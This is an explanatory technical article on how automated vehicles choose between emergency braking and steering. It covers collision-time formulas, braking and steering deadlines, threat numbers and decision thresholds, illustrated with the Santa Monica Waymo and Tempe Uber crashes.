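# How autonomous vehicles choose between braking and steering to avoid a collision

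## The choices open to a vehicle in the last seconds before a crash

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, with nobody on hand to step in during an emergency. When something appears suddenly in its path, it can brake, steer left, steer right, or brake and steer at once. An evasive maneuver is any abrupt braking or steering meant to avoid an imminent collision. Choosing one is hard because the options interfere with one another and the software has a second or two at most to compare them.

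Suppose an automated vehicle is driving at 50 km/h (31 mph) along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 meters ahead. An oncoming car is in the lane to the left. On the right, a cyclist is riding almost level with the vehicle's rear door, in a cycle lane between the vehicle and the parked cars. If the vehicle brakes in its lane, it may not stop before reaching the pedestrian. If it swerves, it risks hitting the oncoming car or the cyclist.

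The usual clock for such a situation is the time to collision: the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if neither changes its motion. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, a set of track tests by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, write it as

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{\text{vehicle}} - v_{\text{object}}}$$

Here the pedestrian has no speed along the road, so a vehicle 20 m away and travelling at 13.9 m/s would reach her crossing point in 1.44 seconds if it did not brake. The calculation does not include her movement across the road, and she might be out of the vehicle's path by then.

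A similar crash happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a nine-year-old girl getting out of a car that was queuing in the opposite lane. She crossed quickly behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban and into the path of an empty Waymo robotaxi traveling at 17 mph. The robotaxi braked and hit her near its front-right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that braking cut the speed to below 6 mph before contact, and that the company's own model estimates a contact speed of about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver. A vehicle that approaches more slowly has more options when a child appears, and the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation,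 *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the robotaxi showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time.

### From the camera to the brakes

After a pedestrian steps into view, the vehicle must complete sensing, tracking, prediction, planning and actuation before it can brake usefully. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) divides the process a little differently, but notes that an evasive maneuver can fail at any stage because every stage takes time.

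The vehicle's sensors cannot detect the pedestrian until the pedestrian clears the van. *OnCue* (2026) presents a method for generating simulated tests with hidden road users. One simple planner collided in all 16 pedestrian tests that gave it 0.5 seconds of visibility, but in at most 20% of tests that gave it 1.5 seconds or more. Even once the pedestrian is visible, the sensors capture the scene only at intervals. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer on which the camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, completes a sweep every 50 milliseconds.

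A single frame can show a pedestrian's position but gives little information about speed. Tracking links detections from several frames to work out the pedestrian's direction and speed. It also guards against false alarms, since an emergency stop for a shadow is itself a hazard, but waiting for more evidence delays braking. The brake monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) requires several consecutive urgent scans, and in simulated crossings it issued its brake command an average of 0.35 seconds before impact. A car at 50 km/h travels less than five meters in that time.

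The software then predicts how the tracked object will move. A pedestrian who freezes at the sight of the vehicle leaves a different gap from one who runs for the far curb, and after a few frames the software may be unable to distinguish the two. It uses the prediction to plan the vehicle's trajectory, which on Saito and colleagues' computer is a list of 50 points, a tenth of a second apart. That computer takes an average of 296 milliseconds from camera shutter to finished plan, within a time budget of 350. Sensor capture and motion control have additional, separate budgets. An earlier version merged its sensor data on a fixed clock, which could add up to 100 milliseconds of waiting.

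The last step is actuation, and brakes take time to reach full force. In a Bosch simulation study, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) assume that the first braking force comes 120 milliseconds after the decision. They also assume that deceleration then builds at 45 m/s³, taking another 0.2 seconds to reach its full 9 m/s². *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models the same lag as a gradual approach to the commanded value and finds that it adds significantly to the stopping distance.

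With the Bosch figures, including 200 milliseconds for detection, the vehicle in the street scene stops after about 16.5 meters and the pedestrian is unhurt. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. With this delay instead of the 200 milliseconds and everything else unchanged, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h. Passing messages between programs on the same computer took 369 of the 522 milliseconds. He and Shi cut the total to 290 milliseconds by using shared memory instead.

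Large neural networks can be slower still. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one such driving model, running on a real vehicle, took a median of 1.50 seconds from the newest camera frame to the finished plan. In the street scene, that plan would arrive after the impact. The model met the project's 1.2-second deadline when the researchers timed only its computation, but the total exceeded the deadline once they included handling the input and publishing the output.

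It is less clear how much delay a vehicle can tolerate. *SWIFT* (2026) added artificial delay to a driving model in simulation, and the model's driving score fell from 75.6 at 100 milliseconds to 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at one second. The test also made the model decide less often as the delay grew, so delay alone may not explain all of the drop. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), collision rates rose from 0–25% with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay to 83–100% with 200. Driving got much worse in both tests with delays of half a second or less, but the models and driving tasks differ, so neither result gives a general limit.

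### What braking and steering need

To avoid a pedestrian by braking alone, the vehicle has to stop before it reaches them, and its stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. Steering moves the vehicle sideways by a meter or two while it keeps most of its speed. This often takes less road than a full stop, but it requires free space beside the vehicle.

That makes steering attractive in this kind of scene. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) presents a system built for pedestrians and cyclists who emerge from behind a standing object, too late for the brakes alone. The system takes the drivable space as given, generates a set of paths within its width, and rejects any path that leaves it or meets a moving object. Steering's shorter distance therefore helps only where there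 is a gap, and on the street with the oncoming car and the cyclist, the system could easily be left with no path.

Braking and steering also share a grip limit, the greatest total acceleration the tires can produce on a given road. The road surface largely determines this limit through the friction coefficient, which Lowe and Guvenç put at 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and 0.05 to 0.3 for ice. Multiplying the coefficient by the acceleration of gravity gives a limit of roughly 8 to 10 m/s² on a dry road and 0.5 to 3 m/s² on ice.

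A vehicle does not automatically detect how much grip the road has. Zimmermann and colleagues replayed 925 real German intersection crashes with a simulated emergency braking system that calculated when to brake as if grip were always full. The actual friction coefficient averaged 0.81 and went as low as 0.18. Unknown friction was the most common reason for failure, at 27.7% of all cases. The system waited until the last moment at which braking would have worked with full grip, and the vehicle could not slow down as quickly as calculated.

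### How the options conflict

A vehicle's last chances to brake and to steer come at different moments. The last point to brake is the latest moment at which full braking still avoids the collision, and the last point to steer is the latest moment at which steering around the object does. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) combines them into a "time to react", which is the longer of the two times remaining. As long as it is above zero, the vehicle can still avoid the collision. However, it can be well above zero when only one option is left. If the vehicle passes the last point to brake because it can still steer, and a cyclist then moves up alongside, blocking its path, it can no longer avoid a collision.

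A vehicle can brake a little or a lot, but it has to pass a pedestrian on one side or the other, because averaging a left swerve and a right swerve would send it straight into the pedestrian. This discrete choice is called the avoidance side. Saito and colleagues show a milder version of the problem from a real drive. Two planners on the same computer produced plans in the same cycle, one continuing straight ahead and the other slowing for a right turn, and a final module had to select between them. Changing sides partway through a swerve takes extra time, because the vehicle must first undo the sideways motion it has already built up.

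Braking and steering share the same tire grip. Tires that are braking at the limit have almost no grip left for turning, so a vehicle that tries to swerve while braking as hard as it can will mostly continue forward. Van der Ploeg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having the vehicle brake briefly and then steer at constant speed. Braking first shifts weight onto the front wheels, which helps them turn the car, and a slower car can follow a tighter curve with the same sideways grip. However, the vehicle gets closer to the obstacle while it brakes, before it has begun to move aside.

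A maneuver that protects one person can injure another. In 2018 a Waymo test driver saw a car on the left move abruptly toward his lane, took over the controls and swerved right, injuring a motorcyclist who had just come out from behind to pass. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that when the company simulated its own software in the same situation after the crash, the car slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and hit nobody. Braking can also cause injuries. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported injuries to test drivers from hard braking, and a sudden stop also puts the people in the car behind at risk.

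### With and without a driver to wait for

Much of the research on these conflicts comes from driver assistance, where the software supports a human driver. Automatic emergency braking and automatic emergency steering brake or steer on their own when a crash is imminent. Until then the driver is in charge, and the designers leave the driver time to act. In Cellina and colleagues' track tests of two production cars, the warning sounded about one second before emergency braking began. The test drivers had to keep the steering wheel as still as they could, because the car might treat steering as a sign that the driver was responding and withhold braking.

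In the Bosch study, the emergency brake stayed off for as long as the driver could still have steered clear. In 14.5% of the crashes, this rule delayed braking until it could no longer prevent the collision. When Zimmermann and colleagues dropped the rule and also gave the system the true road friction, the share of crashes avoided rose from 36.4% to 62.3%. Dropping the rule accounts for only part of that gain.

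The Santa Monica robotaxi was a Level 4 vehicle on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means that within its permitted area and conditions it must handle every emergency without a driver taking over. Such a vehicle has no reason to delay braking in case a driver steers. But the waiting rule was also meant to prevent needless emergency stops, so an automated vehicle needs another way to prevent them. It must also choose which way to steer, which a driver-assistance system can often leave to the driver.

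Such choices have largely moved from the driver to software over time. Lowe and Guvenç begin this history with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, and electronic stability control, which helps keep a turning car from spinning. Both support something the driver is already doing, whereas automatic emergency braking starts a maneuver by itself. Emergency steering took longer. Van der Ploeg and colleagues trace it from Proreta, a project of Darmstadt University of Technology and the supplier Continental, to the first production versions in the Mercedes E-Class and BMW 7 Series in 2017. In those versions, the driver began the swerve and so chose its direction.

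Fully automated driving removes that last human decision. A draft regulation that a UN working party approved in January 2026 requires the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The UN adopted the first global regulations for such vehicles on June 24, and they are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026).

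## The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Engineers usually compare the last point to brake with the last point to steer by expressing both as times to collision, in seconds before impact.

### Deriving the two deadlines

Take a vehicle that closes on an obstacle at speed $v$ and can brake at a constant deceleration $a_b$. It needs $v/a_b$ seconds to bring the closing speed to zero. Its average closing speed during that time is $v/2$, so it uses up $v^2/(2a_b)$ meters of the gap. Without braking, it would cover the same distance in

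$$T_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2/(2a_b)}{v} = \frac{v}{2a_b}$$

The last moment to brake is when the time to collision falls to this value. On a dry road with $a_b$ = 9.81 m/s², that is 0.71 seconds at a closing speed of 50 km/h and 1.42 seconds at 100 km/h.

For steering, the vehicle has to move sideways by a distance $y$ before it reaches the obstacle. If it accelerates sideways at a constant $a_e$, it moves $\tfrac{1}{2}a_e t^2$ in $t$ seconds. Setting this equal to $y$ and adding a delay $\tau_s$ for the steering to respond gives

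$$T_{\text{steer}} = \sqrt{\frac{2y}{a_e}} + \tau_s$$

This formula does not contain the closing speed. The vehicle starts with no sideways motion however fast it is driving forward, and the tires can push it sideways about as hard at 100 km/h as at 50 km/h. The distance it needs to swerve therefore grows in proportion to its speed, while its braking distance grows with the square of its speed.

At low speed, the steering deadline does depend on speed, because a slow car cannot turn tightly enough to use all its sideways grip. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car at 10 to 120 km/h with a limit on how far the steering wheel could turn. The car needed the most time to steer clear at the lowest speeds, and the time was roughly constant at medium and high speeds.

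The braking formula also leaves out the time that brakes take to build up force. Sandblom (2011), in *Filtering and modelling for automotive safety systems*, adds it:

$$T_{\text{brake}} = t_d + \frac{t_r}{2} + \frac{v}{2a_b}$$

Here $t_d$ is the delay before the brakes respond and $t_r$ is the time they take to reach full force. For a car at 54 km/h, with a delay of 0.05 seconds, a build-up of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 10 m/s², the last moment to brake is 1.05 seconds before impact. With no delay or build-up, it would be 0.75 seconds.

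### The speed at which the deadlines cross

Since only the braking deadline grows with speed, there is one closing speed at which the two coincide. Below it, the vehicle can still brake after it has become too late to steer. Above it, the vehicle can still steer after it has become too late to brake. Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues (2014), in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, calculate this crossover as

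$$v = 2a_b\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a_e}}$$

The example uses a deceleration of 9.81 m/s², a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s² and a displacement of 3.6 m, about the width of a lane. This gives a crossover speed of 19.9 m/s, or 71.6 km/h. This is a closing speed, so a vehicle driving at 100 km/h behind another at 40 km/h is below the crossover because it is closing at 60 km/h.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

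| Change to the example | Last point to steer (seconds before impact) | Crossover speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 72 km/h |
| Add a steering delay of 0.1 s | 1.11 | 79 km/h |
| Halve both accelerations | 1.43 | 51 km/h |
| Move aside by only 1 m | 0.53 | 38 km/h |
| Remove all sideways speed before reaching the obstacle | 1.43 | 101 km/h |
| Add the steering delay and Sandblom's brake lag | 1.11 | 58 km/h |

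Ackermann and colleagues include the 0.1-second steering delay when they calculate the time needed to swerve, but not in the crossover formula. Including it there raises the crossover to about 79 km/h. Also including the 0.3-second brake lag from Sandblom's example lowers it to about 58 km/h. The delays in a particular car's brakes and steering can therefore matter as much as its grip.

Halving both accelerations represents a road with half the grip. This doubles the braking deadline but increases the steering deadline only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%, because the acceleration is under a square root. Both maneuvers have to start earlier, and the speed above which steering can start later than braking drops.

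The 101 km/h figure comes from a different kind of swerve. In the basic formula, the vehicle accelerates sideways all the way to the obstacle and passes it with a sideways speed of about 7 m/s. It would then need another 3.6 m of width to stop moving sideways, which takes it across a second lane. To arrive with no sideways speed, it must push one way for half the time and the other way for the other half. It covers $y/2$ in each half, so the total time is

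$$T_{\text{steer}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{y}{a_e}}$$

Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, call the first version a J-maneuver, which ends once the car's front corner is clear of the obstacle. In an S-maneuver, the car finishes with the same heading it started with. A vehicle on a two-lane road needs something closer to the S-maneuver, although it can finish straightening while passing the obstacle.

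Ackermann and colleagues plan a smooth lane change of this sort for their own car. With the example's values, the car has moved only about 2 m sideways by the time the formula gives 3.6 m. Those 2 m are just enough to pass an ordinary car directly ahead. Esquer and colleagues assume a test car 1.8 m wide, a target car 1.6 m wide and a safety gap of 0.2 m, so their test car must move 1.9 m sideways.

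For that displacement and a lateral acceleration of 10 m/s², the basic formula gives 0.62 seconds. The simulated car needed 1.01 seconds at 60 km/h, because its lateral acceleration reached 10 m/s² only at the peak of a smooth path. Braking needed 1.09 seconds at the same speed, so the car could start steering only 0.08 seconds, or 1.4 m of road, later than it could start braking. Below 30 km/h, braking could always start later than steering. From 30 to 60 km/h, which could start later depended on how far aside the car had to move.

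The book *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* notes that a swerve begun 0.6 seconds before a frontal collision is too late even on a dry road. With the lateral acceleration and steering delay of the worked example, the car would move less than 0.9 m sideways before impact.

### Deciding at the earlier deadline

At low closing speeds, the last moment to brake comes after the last moment to steer. Braking also needs no space beside the vehicle, so a system that waits as long as possible brakes at that last moment. At high closing speeds, the last moment to brake comes first, while the car can still steer. If the system doesn't brake by then, it depends on a later swerve to avoid the collision.

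Ackermann and colleagues designed their system for driver assistance, so it leaves the driver as much time as possible to react. It makes the choice in these steps:

1. The system waits until the time to collision with the car ahead falls to the braking time.
2. It compares the braking time with the time needed to swerve. If swerving takes as long or longer, it brakes fully at once.
3. If swerving takes less time, it forecasts whether the next lane will be free at the last point to steer. If not, it brakes fully at once.
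4. If the lane will be free, it waits for the last point to steer and then swerves.

The forecast in step 3 covers the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind in the left lane. For each of them the system calculates a time to collision and a braking time, and requires that

$$TTC_{\text{next lane}} - T_{\text{brake, next lane}} > TTC_{\text{ahead}}$$

This means that after changing lanes, the swerving vehicle will still have time to slow down behind the car ahead in the left lane, and the driver of the car behind will have time to brake. If every vehicle keeps its speed constant, all the times to collision shrink at the same rate, so the system can check in advance, at the last point to brake, and get the same answer as it would at the last point to steer.

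The rule uses the same braking formula for the car behind. The formula doesn't include reaction time, so the driver of that car would have to brake fully the moment the swerve is over. A human driver would probably need an extra second or so.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the logic in two simulated scenarios. In both, the vehicle travels at 100 km/h toward a car moving at 25 km/h. In the first, another car in the left lane is moving at 120 km/h and will not block the swerve. The vehicle reaches the last point to brake about 2.2 seconds into the run. The system forecasts that the left lane will be free and starts to swerve at 3.4 seconds. In the second, the car in the left lane is moving at 150 km/h. There is still room beside the vehicle at 2.2 seconds, but the system forecasts that the faster car will fill it by the last point to steer, so it brakes immediately.

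These runs use a deceleration of 5 m/s², which moves the two deadlines further apart and makes the graphs easier to read. The closing speed is 75 km/h. At the 9.81 m/s² used in the worked example, and with the steering delay included, the crossover is slightly higher, at 79 km/h, so the system would have braked in both scenarios without considering a swerve. The runs show that the forecast can change the decision, but two simulations cannot show how often it would be right.

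A vehicle that delays braking because it forecasts that the next lane will stay clear may hit the obstacle if the forecast is wrong. At 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, with the values of the worked example and the steering delay, the last point to brake is 1.42 seconds before impact and the last point to steer is 1.11 seconds before. If a car moves into the next lane during those 0.3 seconds and the vehicle brakes fully only at the end of them, it still hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h. Braking lightly during the wait would reduce that speed but would also use some of the grip needed for the swerve.

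### Threat numbers

A threat number measures how hard a maneuver would have to be if it started now, whereas a deadline measures how much time is left. The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the greatest deceleration available. The steer threat number is the same ratio for lateral acceleration. A value of 0 means there is no threat, a value of 1 means the maneuver would take all the deceleration or lateral acceleration available, and a value above 1 means the maneuver can no longer avoid the collision. Criticality Metrics' *Steer Threat Number (STN)*, an entry in an online catalogue of danger measures, traces the steering version to work by Jansson in 2005 and Eidehall in 2011.

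Lööf Wettervik and Mattsson (2025), in *Combined braking and steering maneuver for collision avoidance*, calculate the required lateral acceleration as $2y/TTC^2$, and take 0.7 g, or 6.87 m/s², as the most a normal car can manage. For a vehicle approaching at a constant speed, the required deceleration is $v/(2\,TTC)$. Dividing each by its limit, and ignoring delays, gives

$$BTN = \frac{T_{\text{brake}}}{TTC} \qquad\qquad STN = \left(\frac{T_{\text{steer}}}{TTC}\right)^2$$

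Each threat number therefore reaches 1 at the corresponding deadline. When the time to collision halves, the brake threat number doubles but the steer threat number quadruples, so a swerve can look easy until shortly before it becomes impossible.

In the street scene, the vehicle is traveling at 50 km/h, 20 m from the pedestrian. If she stops in the middle of its path, the vehicle has to brake at 4.8 m/s², which gives a brake threat number of 0.49 on a dry road. To pass her with a gap of 0.2 m, a car 1.8 m wide has to move about 1.3 m sideways, which gives a steer threat number of 0.18. At 10 m, the brake threat number is 0.98 and the steer threat number is 0.71. By these numbers, steering is the easier maneuver at both distances, but the calculation does not include the oncoming car or the cyclist.

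Both numbers also depend on the assumed grip. On ice that allows 1 m/s², the brake threat number at 20 m would be 4.8. The replayed German intersection crashes showed that a vehicle may not know how much grip it has. An error in its grip estimate directly causes an error in the threat number.

Engineers use the brake threat number both to trigger braking and to judge tests. The independent brake monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* uses it with the time to collision and the time left to brake, because a small onboard processor can calculate all three predictably. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses a brake threat number below 0.8 as one of three alternative pass criteria, so a test can fail without a crash. *Dual Stress* (2026) sets the braking deadline at the last moment before the number passes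 1, and counts a safety alarm as useful only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before that deadline.

*Model-Based Threat Assessment for Avoiding Arbitrary Vehicle Collisions* (Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg, 2010) extends the idea to all steering, braking and accelerating maneuvers. Its algorithm represents the vehicle as a rectangle and the other object as a polygon that can move, turn and change shape, then estimates which maneuvers would still avoid a collision. In rear-end collisions, it timed automatic braking better than conventional methods did.

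A later paper in Sandblom's thesis, written with Brännström and Hammarstrand, expresses the result as four numbers: the shares of the available tire grip that the vehicle needs to brake, accelerate clear, pass on the left and pass on the right. The situation counts as critical only if all four exceed their limits. If a vehicle would need all its grip to pass on the left but can brake gently instead, the situation is not yet critical. This protects a human driver from unnecessary interventions, but an automated vehicle can start braking well before its last option runs out.

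### Offset, crossing traffic and several obstacles

An obstacle that only partly blocks the lane favors steering, because the vehicle has less far to move sideways but needs the same distance to brake. Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg (2014) found in *Decision-making on when to brake and when to steer* that the right choice in a rear-end conflict depends on the sideways offset between the vehicles. In simulations by Esquer and colleagues, a car approaching a stationary car directly ahead could wait longer to steer than to brake once its speed reached 60 km/h. When the two cars overlapped by half, this happened at 50 km/h, where the car could begin steering 11.9 m away but had to begin braking at 13.2 m.

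The pattern was the same when the car ahead was moving slowly. The thresholds rose to 80 km/h for full overlap and 70 km/h for half overlap, but the closing speeds were again 60 and 50 km/h.

With crossing traffic, the vehicle may only need to slow down enough to arrive after the other road user has left its path. Suppose the pedestrian in the street scene keeps walking and will be clear in 1.8 seconds. The vehicle then needs to brake at only 3.1 m/s² to let her pass, compared with 4.8 m/s² to stop before reaching her. If she stops halfway, the gentler braking is no longer enough. Brännström and colleagues found that the choice between braking and steering at a crossing also depends on the speeds of the vehicles. Accelerating can also be an option if the vehicle can clear the junction before the other one arrives.

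A crossing pedestrian can also make a swerve harder. Esquer and colleagues simulated an adult running out from the curb at 8 km/h, on course to be hit by the middle of the car. Steering failed at every speed they tried, while braking worked up to 40 km/h. Their car always swerved left, the same direction the pedestrian was running, so the distance it had to move aside kept growing.

The system also had to wait until the pedestrian was within 1 m of the car's side before acting, because a pedestrian needs about that much room to stop. At 8 km/h, the runner covers that meter and half the car's width in about 0.86 seconds. The car needs 0.81 seconds to brake from 40 km/h and 0.95 seconds from 50 km/h. The 40 km/h limit therefore comes mostly from the rule about when the system may act.

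Several obstacles are harder to handle than one because a maneuver that avoids one may lead into another. The method in Sandblom's thesis assesses each object separately and keeps only the one with the highest threat, though Sandblom acknowledges that the whole situation may be more dangerous than any single object in it. In the street scene, the oncoming car and the cyclist pose no threat to a vehicle that stays in its lane, and the pedestrian alone would be easy to steer around. The system has to consider all three together to find that braking is the only maneuver left.

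The method in *Multi-target threat assessment for automotive applications* (Eidehall, 2011) searches for escape paths among all the objects and barriers in the scene. If there are none, the system can rule out steering and start braking earlier. Eidehall and Madas developed smoother escape paths that the vehicle can also use to plan and control the swerve. If the system fails to detect a nearby object, such as a cyclist, it may find an escape path that does not exist and brake too late.

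A path can also open up late. In one of Lööf Wettervik and Mattsson's simulated scenarios, the car ahead brakes suddenly on a single lane with guardrails on both sides, just before the road widens to two lanes. The vehicle cannot steer until the guardrails end, and it has to steer before it reaches the other car, so steering has an earliest moment as well as a last one. They calculate when each gap will open, and the vehicle brakes as hard as it can until then. Both of their algorithms avoided a collision whenever the car was physically able to follow the path. But they designed the scenarios so that a path would exist, so the results are little evidence of how often one exists in a real emergency.

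### What constant speed leaves out

The basic formulas assume that the obstacle is stationary or moving at a constant speed. Kovaceva and colleagues note that the most common assumption about a car ahead is that it will keep its speed and its position in the lane. This assumption is least reliable in an emergency, when the other car may have just braked.

Suppose two cars are driving at 50 km/h, 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.6 g. Half a second later, the gap is 11.3 m and the closing speed is only 2.9 m/s. Dividing one by the other gives a time to collision of 3.8 seconds. If the front car keeps braking and the one behind does nothing, they actually collide in 1.5 seconds. A system can avoid this error by including the relative acceleration $a_{\text{rel}}$ and solving

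$$d = v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{rel}}\,t^2$$

for $t$. It then has to estimate the other car's acceleration, which takes several measurements and is less certain than its position. Even this equation applies only until the front car stops.

Braking by the car ahead can also change which maneuver is better. Esquer and colleagues simulated this same 12 m gap. When the front car braked at 0.6 g, the car behind could wait 1.40 seconds before braking and 1.31 seconds before steering. With half overlap, it could wait 1.48 seconds before steering, longer than it could wait to brake. When the front car braked at only 0.2 g, the closing speed stayed low, and even with half overlap the car behind could wait longer to brake (3.03 seconds) than to steer (2.78 seconds).

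*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives separate safe distances for obstacles that are stationary, moving without emergency braking, or braking hard. Each is the vehicle's own braking distance, minus the distance the obstacle is predicted to travel in the meantime, plus a margin. This works as long as the obstacle behaves as predicted, but a car ahead that hits something and stops dead will travel less far than the calculation assumed.

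The steering deadline also depends on the automated vehicle's heading, its rate of turn and the angle of its front wheels at the start of the swerve. A vehicle already turning left will need less time to pass an obstacle on the left than one driving straight, and more time to pass it on the right. Kovaceva and colleagues compared four models of how a car responds to steering, from a single moving point to a model that includes the car's rotation and the sideways slip of its tires. The three simpler models gave inaccurate times for starting the swerve under some conditions.

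## How long to wait before acting on a suspected hazard

The deadlines for braking and steering hold only if the obstacle is real and in the vehicle's path. At first, the software can usually estimate only the probability that it is. A few laser returns at the edge of the lane could come from a person, a plastic bag or spray off a wet road. Another tenth of a second of sensor data might be enough to tell which, but at 54 km/h the vehicle travels 1.5 m in that time.

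### The act-or-wait threshold

Suppose the probability of a real hazard is $p$, and the vehicle must either brake hard now or not at all. A needless emergency stop costs $C_{\text{false}}$. Failing to brake for a real hazard costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and not braking has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

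$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake once the probability of hitting someone passes 1%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. With the 1% threshold, the vehicle should brake even when the probability is just above 1%, although about 99 of every 100 such stops will be needless.

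*Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) applies similar reasoning one step earlier, to decide which of an object detector's outputs to trust. According to the paper, a threshold that ignores how harmful each kind of error is typically discards many correct detections relative to the number of false ones it removes.

The formula treats the choice as now or never, but a vehicle can usually take another look. The cost of waiting is then only $D$, the extra harm that the delay causes if the hazard is real. If the next look is certain to settle the question, $D$ takes the place of $C_{\text{miss}}$:

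$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + D}$$

Well before the last point to brake, $D$ is zero and the threshold is 1, so the vehicle loses nothing by waiting. Past that point, $D$ rises and the threshold drops. A real vehicle should act somewhat earlier than the threshold implies, because one more sensor reading seldom removes all doubt and the software may have overestimated the grip.

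### What a short delay costs

Take a vehicle traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s², with an obstacle 16 m ahead. Ignoring brake lag, it needs 14.1 m to stop, so immediate braking avoids the collision with 1.9 m to spare. If it waits $t_w$ seconds first, it hits the obstacle at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a_b\,(d - v\,t_w)}$$

If the vehicle waits 0.2 seconds before acting, the impact speed is about 15 km/h. It rises to 34 km/h with a delay of 0.5 seconds and to 52 km/h, almost the original speed, with a delay of one second.

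Impact speed rises fastest just after the delay uses up the 1.9 m of spare distance, which takes 0.13 seconds. A vehicle that brakes a tenth of a second later than that hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few meters before it stops, and the delay removes those meters.

Even a modest check for false alarms can delay braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a brake monitor that receives a scan every tenth of a second. Once the monitor has a reliable speed for an object, it waits for three urgent scans in a row, which takes at least 0.2 seconds from the first to the third. Until it has a reliable speed, it can brake after two scans that show an object within the vehicle's braking distance, or after one if the object is very close and blocks enough of the path. Requiring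 fewer scans would save time but would probably let more false alarms through.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system and an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The SUV was traveling at 44 mph and could have stopped in less than a quarter of that distance.

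The system didn't brake because it never predicted that the pedestrian would walk into the SUV's path. It based its predictions on an object's class and earlier positions. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

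| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
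| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that needed more than 7 m/s² of braking or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³.

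When Uber's system detected an emergency, it began a one-second delay called "action suppression". It held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake only if it could still avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

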